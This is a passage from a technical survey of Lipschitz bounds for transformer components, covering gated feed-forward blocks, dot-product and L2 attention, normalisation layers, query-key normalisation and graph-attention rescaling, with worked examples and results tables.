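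A row norm is never larger than the spectral norm of the same matrix, so a bound using only spectral norms is also valid but can be looser. For example, if W_g and W_v each have four times as many rows as columns, all singular values equal to 1, and rows of equal length, then each row has length 1/2. With d = 4,096, τ = 1 and s_o = 1, Pethick's bound is about 34, whereas spectral norms alone would give about 67. Pethick's Sparrow optimiser therefore controls both norms of W_g and W_v.

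The same argument works for a squared ReLU block with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. Without biases, its bound is

2√d · ω · s₁ · s₂ · r₁.

An ordinary ReLU block has the bound s₁s₂, which needs neither a row norm nor normalised inputs.

For sigmoid gates, the row norm is the only norm of the gate matrix needed for a Lipschitz bound. Some models, including Qwen3-Next, multiply the outputs of their attention heads by such gates. Suppose the joined head outputs have Lipschitz bound L_U and length at most M for each token. If r_a is the row norm of the gate matrix and s_O is the spectral norm of W_O, Pethick's bound for the gated layer is s_O(L_U + M·r_a/4). L_U and M are finite only if the inputs to attention are bounded.

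Normalised inputs make these bounds finite, but large weights can still make them very large. In Llama 2 7B, a few tokens develop activations several orders of magnitude above the usual level. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these mainly to SwiGLU blocks, even though their input z is normalised. For these tokens, SiLU(W_g z) is close to W_g z, so each output entry is approximately quadratic in z. In the affected entries, a single direction u dominates, and the output is about λ(u·z)² for a very large λ. The slope along u is about 2λ(u·z), so the block is also most sensitive to z at the tokens with extreme outputs.

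## How attention is bounded when its inputs are bounded

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound, but it does have one on inputs whose token vectors all have norm at most R. Its Jacobian is continuous because the formula uses only exponentials, products and division by a positive sum. These inputs form a compact set, so the norm of the Jacobian has a finite maximum on it. Because the set is also convex, this maximum is the Lipschitz constant. In practice, a transformer's normalisation layers enforce the limit R.

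Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out much of how the Lipschitz constant of a single attention head depends on R, the sequence length n and the weights. They used the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence. Below, V is the value matrix W_V, and A = W_Q W_Kᵀ/√d_h combines the query and key matrices. Token i's score with token j is then xᵢ·Axⱼ, which is at most S = ‖A‖R² in absolute value.

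### Two upper bounds

The general bound of Castin and colleagues is

√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^(1/2).

For long sequences, it grows in proportion to √n. With a causal mask, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1.

The proof moves each token j by a small vector εⱼ and follows the effect on output i. The output changes for three reasons:

- The values move. With the attention weights held fixed, this changes the output by V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼεⱼ.
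- The keys move, which changes the weights. This adds at most ‖V‖ · S · (Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖εⱼ‖²)^(1/2).
- The query moves, which also changes the weights. This adds at most ‖V‖ · S · ‖εᵢ‖.

The factor S appears because the tokens lie in a ball of radius R, so their variance under any set of attention weights is at most R². The factor n appears because one token's key and value can affect all n outputs, while its query affects only its own output. The √3 comes from the inequality (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²).

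Summing the squares over all outputs gives the masked bound, √3 ‖V‖ (S²(n + 1) + n)^(1/2). The published theorem for unmasked attention has 4n + 1 in place of n + 1, but its proof also gives n + 1.

The other bound doesn't depend on the length at all:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

When its inputs are bounded, attention has a Lipschitz bound that does not depend on the number of tokens, n. This follows from calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues (2023), who replaced the sequence with a probability distribution over tokens (the mean-field setting, which describes the limit of infinitely many tokens). The Lipschitz constant cannot keep growing with n because every score lies between −S and S. No token can therefore receive more than e^(2S)/n of the weight in any row of an unmasked head, or more than e^(2S) in total over the n rows.

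For realistic sequence lengths, the general bound is far smaller than the length-independent one. With ‖V‖ = 1, ‖A‖R² = 10 and n = 1,000, the general bound is about 1,100 (or 550 with n + 1), while the length-independent bound is about 1.5 × 10¹⁰. For the same ‖V‖ and ‖A‖R², the length-independent bound is smaller only beyond about 10¹⁷ tokens.

Scores are larger in real models than in this example. Castin and colleagues' measurements on the text encoder BERT and on GPT-2 imply that ‖A‖R² is at least about 100. When ‖A‖R² is 100, the general bound for 1,000 tokens is about 11,000 and the length-independent bound is about 10⁸⁹.

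### An input that attains the √n growth

Castin and colleagues constructed inputs at which the slope grows like √n, so the upper bound's √n growth rate is tight.

Suppose V is the identity and A has a negative eigenvalue −g with a unit eigenvector u. Place the first token at Ru and the other n − 1 tokens at −Ru. Each token in the large cluster has a score of gR² with the first token and −gR² with every token in its own cluster. Its weight on the first token is therefore

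1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−2gR²)).

For gR² = 10 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.999998, so 999 outputs are almost exact copies of the first token. Moving that token by a small distance ε moves each of those outputs by about ε, so together they move a Euclidean distance of about √999 · ε, or 32ε.

If A has a positive eigenvalue instead, the large cluster goes at Ru/2, and the exponent is eight times smaller. In general, let γ be the larger of the most negative eigenvalue's magnitude and one eighth of the largest positive eigenvalue. The Lipschitz constant is then at least √(n − 1)/2 for every sequence length n up to 1 + e^(2γR²). Castin and colleagues found γR² on the order of 100 to 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2, so this range covers any possible text.

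The upper bound therefore grows with n at the right rate, but it is still well above the slope of 32 in this example. The factor S in the bound comes from changes in the attention weights, and here the weights are so close to 0 and 1 that they barely change. If both clusters are moved inwards until gR² is about 3.45, each token in the large cluster divides its attention equally between the first token and the rest. Moving the first token as before then also shifts the weights, and the slope rises to about 70.

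When n is close to e^(2γR²), this equal division occurs at the full radius R. Castin and colleagues show that the constant is then at least about (γR²/2)e^(γR²) for large R, so any bound that holds for all lengths must grow exponentially with R², though perhaps with a smaller exponent than 2‖A‖R².

Attention's local Lipschitz constant is not necessarily large for long sequences. For example, it is 1 at any length if all the tokens are identical and V is the identity.

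### Very large inputs

The general bound grows with R², but at almost every input the local constant stops growing. Castin and colleagues show this by fixing a sequence of tokens and multiplying all of them by a growing number R. The gaps between scores grow like R², so each token's attention concentrates on the token with the highest score. The effect of changing weights is proportional to R² times a factor that shrinks exponentially as the softmax saturates, so it vanishes. Each output then copies one value, and the local constant is at most about ‖V‖√n, whatever R is.

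The exceptions are sequences in which some token has a tie for its highest score. These form a set of measure zero, so a sequence drawn at random from the ball is an exception with probability zero. The earlier example with tokens 0, −R and R is an exception because the token at zero has the same score with all three, and the slope there grows like R².

The two results are consistent because inputs near a tie are also sensitive, and the set of such inputs has positive measure. At R = 100, the slope in that example is about 6,667, but moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.46. Random sampling would seldom find the steep region, but a Lipschitz bound must hold there too.

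Castin and colleagues consider this limit too simple a model of real attention, where each token usually attends to several others. It does explain why √n appears even when the weights don't change, since many outputs can copy the same token.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues also measured local constants on text. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, ran them through a model, and recorded the inputs to individual attention layers. At 100 tokens, a layer's Jacobian has 76,800 rows and columns. They found its largest singular value without building the full matrix by using power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose.

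In two pretrained versions of BERT and a GPT-2 with random weights, the local constant grew roughly like n^(1/4). At that rate, the constant doubles when the text becomes 16 times longer, compared with four times longer at the worst-case rate of √n.

Castin and colleagues then fed the same layers two-cluster inputs like the one above, and the constant grew like √n, as the theory predicts. For the BERT models, the constructed tokens were about as long as the tokens from real text, so the worst-case rate doesn't require unusually large inputs. For the random GPT-2, shorter tokens gave slower growth, so they had to use tokens of length 100, compared with an average of about 28 on text.

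In pretrained GPT-2, however, the local constant sometimes grew faster than √n on ordinary text. This doesn't contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed R, because in GPT-2 R varies with n. The model learns a separate vector for each position, so the average norm of its token vectors changes with sequence length, even after normalisation.

All of these sequences had at most 100 tokens, so the n^(1/4) rate is uncertain for the much longer contexts of current models. The measurements also cover only attention. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed Jacobians for each part of a trained language model and found that attention and the feed-forward blocks amplify perturbations, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the amplification.

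### A bound that uses the attention weights

The general bound depends only on the size of the tokens. Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a local bound that also uses the attention weights at a given input X:

‖J(X)‖ ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ‖).

Here P is the matrix of attention weights, pᵢ is its i-th row as a column vector, and all norms are spectral norms. The last factor is the norm of the softmax Jacobian for the most sensitive row. It never exceeds 1/2, and Yudin and colleagues give a simple formula that limits it further. If p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest weights in a row, the norm is at most

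g₁ = p₍₁₎(1 − p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎)

and at least p₍₂₎. For a row that splits its attention equally between two tokens, g₁ is 1/2. For weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 it is 0.135, and for n equal weights it is 1/n. The softmax Jacobian is therefore small when attention is either concentrated on one token or spread evenly over many. On a large vision transformer, g₁ was close to the exact norm.

The whole head can still be sensitive when attention is spread evenly, because the factor ‖X‖² can be as large as nR², which cancels the 1/n. For example, with the tokens 0, −R and R, the token at zero attends evenly to all three, and the slope there is steep.

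Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, reaches a similar conclusion with another measure of softmax sensitivity. Emadi measures the input change by the largest change in any one score, and the output change by the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. Sensitivity is highest when some group of tokens holds exactly half of the weight, as in (1/2, 1/2) or an even spread over 1,000 tokens. In three 774-million-parameter language models that Emadi trained, the average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174 early in training, but at least half of the sampled rows in every layer stayed close to maximum sensitivity.

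The local bound of Yudin and colleagues can also be looser than the general bound of Castin and colleagues. For example, put two tokens at Ru and 998 at −Ru, with V equal to the identity, Au = −‖A‖u and ‖A‖R² = 10. Each token at −Ru splits its attention equally between the two tokens at Ru, so the softmax norm is about 1/2, and ‖X‖² is 1,000R². The local bound is about 10,000, and the general bound is 1,100. The true local constant is about 22, because shifting attention between two identical tokens doesn't change the output.

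A variant of the same proof avoids the factor ‖X‖² but no longer uses the attention weights. It gives

‖V‖ √n (1 + 2‖A‖R²),

which is about 664 in the earlier example with 1,000 tokens. This improves on the published 1,100, though not on the 550 that Castin and colleagues' own proof gives.

Yudin and colleagues computed the local bound on real images for the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, using 100 inputs of 1,500 tokens each. It was smaller than both the bound of Castin and colleagues and an older bound that grows with n². Yudin and colleagues did not compute the true Lipschitz constants because that would have taken too much computation, so it is unknown how far the local bound is above them.

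#### Penalising sensitive attention weights

Yudin and colleagues turned g₁ into a training penalty called JaSMin. Its simplest form sums the logarithm of the largest g₁ in each attention head and adds λ times that sum to the training loss. This pushes attention to be either concentrated or evenly spread. Another form uses the ratio g₁/g_k, where g_k is the same formula applied to the k-th and (k + 1)-th largest weights. Keeping this ratio small favours attention spread evenly over at least k tokens.

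They tested the penalty on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The comparison method, Specformer, penalises the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered images and under two attacks. PGD changes the image in several small steps that raise the model's loss, and AutoAttack combines several stronger attacks. The fractions are the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

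| Training | Unaltered | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90.90 | 26.85 | 12.91 | 2.12 |
| Specformer, value matrices only, λ = 0.01 | 90.91 | 29.39 | 14.28 | 2.39 |
| JaSMin, k = 10, λ = 0.001 | 90.94 | 29.99 | 15.39 | 2.48 |
| JaSMin, k = 10, λ = 0.01, averaged over tokens | 89.10 | 33.51 | 19.58 | 3.72 |

The weaker JaSMin penalty slightly raised accuracy under attack without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The stronger penalty raised accuracy under the larger PGD attack by about half, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by nearly two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, JaSMin with k = 10 and λ = 0.001 raised accuracy under the larger attack from 19.71% to 26.35%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.56% to 98.21%.

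JaSMin also lowered the measured Jacobian norm of the whole model, whereas Specformer hardly changed the average norm. But accuracy under AutoAttack never exceeded 4.4% on either dataset. A model can have a small Jacobian at an image and still be steep nearby, because the attention weights change with the image. A robustness certificate would need a bound that holds throughout a neighbourhood of the image.

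### What length dependence means for long contexts

With a bound that grows like √n, going from 1,000 tokens to a million makes the guarantee about 32 times weaker. This growth also makes it hard to build an attention layer with a fixed Lipschitz bound. The simplest way is to divide the layer's output by its bound, but the divisor must then cover the longest permitted input. In the example with ‖A‖R² = 10, a model that accepts 100,000 tokens would need a divisor of about 11,000, although about 350 would be enough for a text of 100 tokens.

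Castin and colleagues expect that dividing by the length-independent bound would dramatically reduce expressive power on short sequences. They consider dividing by the general bound promising when the sequence length is fixed, as in vision transformers that cut every image into the same number of patches.

The dependence on length disappears in the per-token norm, which Emadi uses. Attention averages the values, and an average can't move further than the value that moves most. For inputs of length at most R, Emadi's bound for one head, leaving out the output matrix W_O, is

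‖W_V‖ (1 + 2R²‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√d_h),

which doesn't contain n. If ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√d_h equals ‖A‖, the running example gives 21 at every length. Converting this to the Euclidean norm costs a factor of √n, and for 1,000 tokens the result is 664, the same as from the variant of Yudin and colleagues' proof.

The choice of norm matters even more in a deep network, because the product rule multiplies the layers' bounds. Twelve attention layers with a factor of √n each contribute n⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 tokens. The bound in the per-token norm doesn't have this factor, but its factor of 21 still multiplies from layer to layer.

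Language models predict the next token from the final output vector alone, so a per-token bound is enough to limit how far that prediction can move. It is also enough for a classifier that averages the output vectors. If a model sums them, n small changes can add up, so the bound on the sum grows in proportion to n.

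## Normalisation layers and their behaviour near zero

Normalisation layers rescale each token to a roughly standard length. This gives attention and gated units the bounded inputs that their Lipschitz bounds require. The product rule also requires a bound for the normalisation layer itself. The standard layers have a global bound only because their formulas contain a small constant ε, and that bound is large.

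### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

Let x be a token with d entries, and let r = ‖x‖/√d be its root-mean-square (RMS) entry. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, computes

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/√(r² + ε).

The entries of γ are learned gains. The stabiliser ε prevents division by zero and is typically 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶.

LayerNorm is older. It subtracts the mean m of the entries and divides by their standard deviation s, also called the token's spread:

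LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m)/√(s² + ε) + β,

where β is a learned bias.

Since r/√(r² + ε) is below 1, the output of RMSNorm is never longer than √d times the largest gain. For LayerNorm, this bound increases by the length of β. With d = 4,096 and gains of 1, RMSNorm keeps every token in any text within radius R = 64.

Most current transformers normalise before each block, computing x + block(norm(x)). The original design normalised afterwards, computing norm(x + block(x)). Castin and colleagues point out that attention receives normalised tokens in both designs, because in the original design the tokens come from the previous layer's normalisation.

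Batch normalisation is common in image networks. After training, it uses a stored mean and variance for each feature instead of computing them from the input, so it is a linear map plus a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |γᵢ|/√(σᵢ² + ε), where σᵢ² is the stored variance of feature i (*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, 2026).

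### Without the stabiliser

With ε = 0 and gains of 1, RMSNorm becomes √d·x/‖x‖, which projects every nonzero token onto a sphere of radius √d. At zero the formula gives 0/0, and no choice of value there makes the function continuous. For a unit vector u and a small positive number h, the tokens hu and −hu are 2h apart, but their outputs √d·u and −√d·u are 2√d apart. The ratio of output distance to input distance, √d/h, grows without limit as h shrinks.

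The function is also steep near zero. Lengthening a token doesn't change its output, but moving it a small distance δ perpendicular to itself rotates it by about δ/‖x‖ and moves the output by about √d·δ/‖x‖. The slope in that direction is therefore √d/‖x‖, or 1/r. As with the square root, a Lipschitz bound holds only for inputs at least some fixed distance from zero.

LayerNorm has the same problem at every token whose entries are all equal, however large its norm. For example, LayerNorm maps (5 + h, 5 − h) to (1, −1) for any positive h and to (−1, 1) for any negative h. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), who built the vision transformer *LipsFormer* from Lipschitz components, conclude that LayerNorm is not Lipschitz, and Luo and colleagues repeat this in their review. The conclusion is correct for the formula they analyse, which has no ε.

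### With the stabiliser

If all the gains equal g, the Jacobian of RMSNorm is

J(x) = g/√(r² + ε) · (I − xxᵀ/(d(r² + ε))).

The Jacobian J of RMSNorm stretches directions perpendicular to x by g/√(r² + ε), where r is the root mean square of x and g is the gain shared by all coordinates. It stretches the direction along x by gε/(r² + ε)^(3/2), which is never larger. Both factors are greatest at x = 0, where J is g/√ε times the identity, so the Lipschitz constant of RMSNorm is exactly g/√ε. If the gains differ, the largest |γᵢ| replaces g.

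With a gain of 1, this constant is about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. It is the same in the per-token norm and in the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence, because the layer normalises each token separately.

LayerNorm has the same bound. Subtracting the mean m is an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector, and the rest is RMSNorm applied to x − m. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) and *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) both prove the bound from the Jacobian. With equal gains, LayerNorm reaches the bound at every token whose entries are all equal. With unequal gains, the true constant can be slightly lower, but it is at least √(1 − 1/d) times the bound.

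The slope falls quickly as the input moves away from these points. For RMSNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵ and a gain of 1, it is about 95 at r = 0.01, 10 at r = 0.1, 1 at r = 1 and 0.01 at r = 100. The bound would therefore be much smaller if inputs were guaranteed a minimum spread. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves that LayerNorm has the bound max|γᵢ|/√(v₀ + ε) on tokens whose variance is at least v₀, but a standard transformer does not guarantee such a minimum.

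*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) measured the effect of a small spread in a looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. The block's local Lipschitz constant rose to about 980 when the model's internal state and the input to each loop were shrunk until the tokens' spread was 0.004. Perturbations introduced in this shrunken state grew by a factor of up to 147 over the next eight loops, but every perturbed run eventually returned to its original fixed point.

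The large constant also compounds with depth. Under the product rule, 24 normalisation layers with constant 316 contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰. This is the exact constant if the layers follow one another directly, because a token at zero stays at zero, where every layer is steepest. However, the steep region shrinks just as fast, and after 24 layers it contains only tokens with r below about 10⁻⁶⁰. For tokens with a large spread, normalisation can instead reduce differences. Emadi shows that the product of the normalisation slopes is at most the product of max|γᵢ|/√(s² + ε) over the layers. This bound shrinks geometrically with depth if every factor stays below a fixed number less than 1. Emadi did not test experimentally whether trained transformers meet this condition.

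### Why normalised attention can still lack a bound

Attention has a Lipschitz bound on a sphere, and RMSNorm without ε puts every token on a sphere, but the two together do not inherit that bound because RMSNorm without ε is not Lipschitz near zero. Castin and colleagues write RMSNorm without ε as a projection onto the unit sphere, with the gains absorbed into the attention weights, and propose applying their attention bound with R = 1.

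The attention bound limits the change in the output to a multiple of the distance between the normalised tokens. The argument fails because a bound for normalisation followed by attention must use the distance between the original tokens, which can be arbitrarily smaller.

With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so normalisation followed by attention gives it the output V·norm(x₁), where V is the value matrix. If x₁ moves from hu to −hu, this output changes sign but not size, however small h is. Unless Vu = 0, the combined map therefore jumps at x₁ = 0 and has no Lipschitz bound.

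The stabiliser removes the jump, and the bound for the pair is then g/√ε times the bound for attention on tokens of length at most R. In the earlier example with ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 10, where A combines the query and key matrices, the per-token bound for attention was 21. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a gain of 1, the bound for the pair is 21 × 316, or about 6,600.

This product is not very loose, because attention and normalisation can both be steep at the same input. Suppose V is the identity and Au = ‖A‖u. Suppose also that one token is at zero and the others are long enough that normalisation sends half of them very close to Ru and half very close to −Ru. The token at zero attends evenly to all of them, so the slope of its output with respect to its own normalised value is about ‖A‖R² = 10. Normalisation has its maximum slope of 316 at that token, so the slope of normalisation followed by attention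 is about 3,160.

A small ε also raises the Lipschitz bound for gated units. Pethick's SwiGLU bound came to about 34 in the earlier example, which used RMSNorm with a gain of 1 and ε = 1. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the factor ω in that bound rises from 1/2 to 1/(2√ε) ≈ 158, and the bound rises to about 10,600.

### Non-expansive normalisers

A function is non-expansive if it has a Lipschitz bound of 1, so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. RMSNorm is non-expansive when its gain is at most √ε. Lowering the gain to 0.003 while keeping ε = 10⁻⁵ would achieve little, because the next layer would need weights about 316 times larger to restore the usual scale. Pethick instead raises ε, setting g = τ and ε = τ², which gives

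τx/√(τ² + r²).

As before, τ limits the RMS entry of the output. Unlike ordinary RMSNorm, this version doesn't lengthen short tokens. No normaliser that has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and sends zero to zero can lengthen them, because its output can't be further from zero than its input.

Pethick's other normaliser leaves a token unchanged if r is at most a chosen value a, which is smaller than τ. For longer tokens, it keeps the direction and changes the RMS entry to

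a + (τ − a)·tanh((r − a)/(τ − a)),

which levels off at τ. The proof that it is non-expansive works for any normaliser that keeps a token's direction and changes its RMS entry from r to h(r), where h is a smooth, increasing, concave function with h(0) = 0 and slope at most 1 at zero. The Jacobian stretches by h′(r) along the token and by h(r)/r across it. Because h is concave, h′(r) ≤ h(r)/r ≤ 1.

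The table compares the RMS entry of the output for three normalisers. Both of Pethick's use τ = 1, and the saturating one uses a = 1/2.

| RMS entry of input | RMSNorm, gain 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ | RMSNorm, gain 1, ε = 1 | Saturating normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.953 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.447 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.881 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
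| Lipschitz constant | 316 | 1 | 1 |

Pethick introduced the saturating version for models that apply one block repeatedly to reach a fixed point, a state the block leaves unchanged. RMSNorm with ε = τ² strictly reduces every distance, so a block that combines it with other non-expansive layers has at most one fixed point. The saturating normaliser doesn't change short token vectors, so a block that uses it can have several fixed points, and different inputs can lead to different ones.

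### Centring, elementwise tanh and no normalisation

Qi and colleagues keep the centring step of LayerNorm but not the division by the spread. Their CenterNorm computes

γ ⊙ (d/(d − 1))·(x − m) + β.

When all its gains are 1, CenterNorm has a Lipschitz constant of d/(d − 1), where d is the number of features. For d = 768, this is about 1.001. Dropping the factor d/(d − 1) from the layer would make the constant exactly 1. The gains can grow during training, so maintaining a bound also requires limiting them.

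CenterNorm doesn't limit the length of a token, so dot-product attention after it still has no global Lipschitz bound. LipsFormer therefore changes the attention formula as well. This matters less in *LipShiFT* (2025), which uses CenterNorm in a vision model that shifts features between neighbouring positions instead of using attention.

Qi and colleagues compared normalisers by training a small LipsFormer for 100 epochs on ImageNet. It reached 81.6% accuracy with CenterNorm and 80.3% with no normalisation, but did not converge with LayerNorm. The model included LipsFormer's other changes, and its training omitted warmup, the usual initial period of smaller training steps, so this result doesn't show that LayerNorm generally prevents training.

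Applying tanh to each entry has Lipschitz constant 1 and keeps every token's norm below √d, since the outputs lie between −1 and 1. With an input scale α and gains γᵢ, the constant becomes |α|·max|γᵢ|. However, tanh maps all large entries close to ±1, which can change the token's direction. For example, entries of 3 and 6 become 0.995 and 0.99999, so the next layer receives nearly equal values, whereas RMSNorm with equal gains preserves their ratio.

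Removing normalisation avoids the factor g/√ε, but something else must then limit the norms of the tokens that reach attention. Newhouse and colleagues cap the norms of the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the weight matrices. From these caps they calculate the maximum norm a token can have at each layer, and use it in the attention bound. The same model diverged in training when they removed the limits on the weights.

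### Query-key normalisation

Query-key normalisation rescales the queries and keys inside an attention head. A common form replaces each query q with

q/√(‖q‖² + ε)

and does the same for the keys. The dot product of a query and a key then lies between −1 and 1, and the model multiplies it by a scale t to get the score. This prevents the scores from growing without limit during training, which can make training unstable. If W_Q is the query matrix, the map from a token to its normalised query has Lipschitz constant ‖W_Q‖/√ε, which it reaches at zero.

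Query-key normalisation alone doesn't give attention a global Lipschitz bound, because the values can still be arbitrarily far apart. The earlier example with one-dimensional tokens 0, −s and s shows this when all the weights and the scale t equal 1. For large s, the normalised keys of the second and third tokens are very close to −1 and 1, and the slope of the first token's normalised query is 1/√ε. The slope of the first output is then about 2s/(3√ε), which grows in proportion to s, whereas without the normalisation it grows in proportion to s². But at s = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the slope is about 21,000 with the normalisation and 6,667 without it, and it remains larger with the normalisation until s reaches about 316.

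A global bound also requires limiting the values. LipsFormer normalises the values along with the queries and keys. Normalising the tokens before attention, as most transformers already do, also limits the values, and Pethick notes that this makes query-key normalisation unnecessary for a Lipschitz bound.

Qi and colleagues prove bounds for LipsFormer's attention that are proportional to 1/√ε. Newhouse and colleagues report that the official LipsFormer code sets ε to 0 in query-key normalisation, and they warn that this may make a Lipschitz bound impossible. With ε = 0, the normalised query abruptly reverses direction when the original query passes through zero. For example, suppose t = 1 and the query points towards one token's key and directly away from another's. Their scores of 1 and −1 swap when the query passes through zero, and the first token's share of the attention the two receive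 falls at once from 88% to 12%. If the tokens' values differ, the output can jump too.

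## Attention forms built to have a Lipschitz bound

Researchers have designed several alternatives to dot-product attention that have a Lipschitz bound. They change how a head scores pairs of tokens, how it turns scores into weights, or what it does with the weighted average. Some have a bound over all inputs, while others have one only when the norms of the token vectors are bounded.

### L2 attention

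With dot products, a token can divide its attention between two others that are arbitrarily far apart. Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key:

Pᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d_h),

where ∝ means that the head rescales each row to add up to 1. The squared distance equals ‖qᵢ‖² − 2qᵢ·kⱼ + ‖kⱼ‖², and ‖qᵢ‖² cancels in the softmax because it is the same for every key. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on long keys, and it costs about the same to compute. Kim and colleagues timed one epoch of training for a five-layer transformer at 110 seconds with dot products and 115 with L2 attention.

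L2 attention has a global bound only if queries and keys use the same matrix, W_Q = W_K. A token's key is then at distance 0 from its own query, so its score with itself is always the highest. The weights on other tokens fall exponentially with squared distance, which outweighs the growth in distance. In the earlier example of one-dimensional tokens 0, −s and s, with all weight matrices equal to 1, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token never exceeds about 1.65. At s = 10 it is almost exactly 1, compared with 67 for dot-product attention.

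When W_Q and W_K differ, a query can be equally far from two keys that are themselves far apart. Suppose a token x has query 2x and key x, and the two tokens are s and 3s. The first token's query, 2s, lies midway between the keys, so it divides its attention equally however large s is. The slope of its output with respect to the second token is 1/2 − s², which is unbounded as s grows. Kim and colleagues prove that this form of attention has no Lipschitz bound whenever W_K has full column rank and differs from W_Q.

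Using one matrix restricts the head, because a token's attention weight on another token can never exceed its weight on itself, and the score of token i with token j always equals the score of j with i.

The head must also multiply the tokens by A = W_Q W_Qᵀ/√d_h before applying the value matrix. Without this step, shifting attention weight between tokens could move the output arbitrarily far, because the tokens could be far apart in a direction that the key projection discards.

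#### How the bound grows with length

Let yⱼ = W_Qᵀxⱼ/d_h^(1/4), so that the score of tokens i and j is −‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖². The main step in the proof is the inequality

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² ≤ c, where c·e^(c+1) = N − 1

and N is the number of tokens. In the worst case, all the other tokens are at the same squared distance, 1 + c, from token i. Each has little weight, but there are N − 1 of them. The number c grows slightly more slowly than log N. It is about 4.4 for 1,000 tokens and 10.5 for a million.

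For a single head, this inequality leads to the bound

‖A‖ ‖W_V‖ ‖W_O‖ (4c + 1)

in the per-token norm, and √N times as much in the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence. If the three norms are 1, the per-token bound is about 19 for 1,000 tokens and 43 for a million, while the Euclidean bound is about 590 and 43,000. Kim and colleagues state their theorem for several heads, with a bound of order log N in the maximum norm and √N log N in the Euclidean norm. A similar result holds with a causal mask.

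The tightness of the maximum-norm bound was tested by searching for the steepest inputs with one-dimensional tokens and N between 100 and 1,000. The largest slopes found grew at the same rate as the bound but stayed below it.

#### Invertible attention in a language model

A residual connection x + f(x) is invertible if f has a Lipschitz bound below 1. Kim and colleagues used this to build invertible attention by dividing L2 attention by its Lipschitz bound in the maximum norm. They tested it by training transformers to predict text from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, one character at a time. The table gives the test loss (negative log-likelihood, so lower is better) for models trained with a fixed learning rate.

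| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2, W_Q = W_K | L2, W_Q = W_K, divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed to train | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Dividing by the bound made shallow models clearly worse, but adding layers removed most of the difference. The invertible model reached a loss of 1.029 with 16 layers, while the best dot-product model reached 1.017 with 8. The L2 model without this division had the lowest loss, 1.008 with 12 layers.

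In separate runs with a tuned learning-rate schedule, switching from dot products to L2 distance made almost no difference as long as W_Q and W_K could differ. Making them equal raised the loss slightly. Adding the lost parameters back elsewhere did not help, so the equality constraint itself seems to cause part of the increase.

### Rescaled scores in graph attention

A graph attention network updates each node of a graph with a weighted average over its neighbours. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, showed that gradients explode in deep networks of this kind. Their remedy, LipschitzNorm, divides the scores by a number computed from the inputs. When the score of input xⱼ is its dot product with a learned query vector q, the rescaled score is

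q·xⱼ / (‖Q‖_F · maxₗ ‖xₗ‖).

Here Q contains all the learned query vectors, and its Frobenius norm ‖Q‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Doubling every input leaves the weights unchanged. As the inputs grow, the scores become proportionally less sensitive, which cancels the growth that makes dot-product attention unbounded.

With n inputs and m outputs, the layer has the global bound

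e√(m/n) + √8

in the Euclidean norm. If m = n, this is about 5.5 at any length. Dasoulas and colleagues prove a more general theorem for any score function divided by a number c(X). It requires c to be large enough to limit the scores, and to limit the slopes of both the score function and c relative to the longest input.

The price is that attention can't focus on one token in a long sequence. If all scores lie between −S and S, a single token can receive at most

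e^(2S)/(e^(2S) + N − 1)

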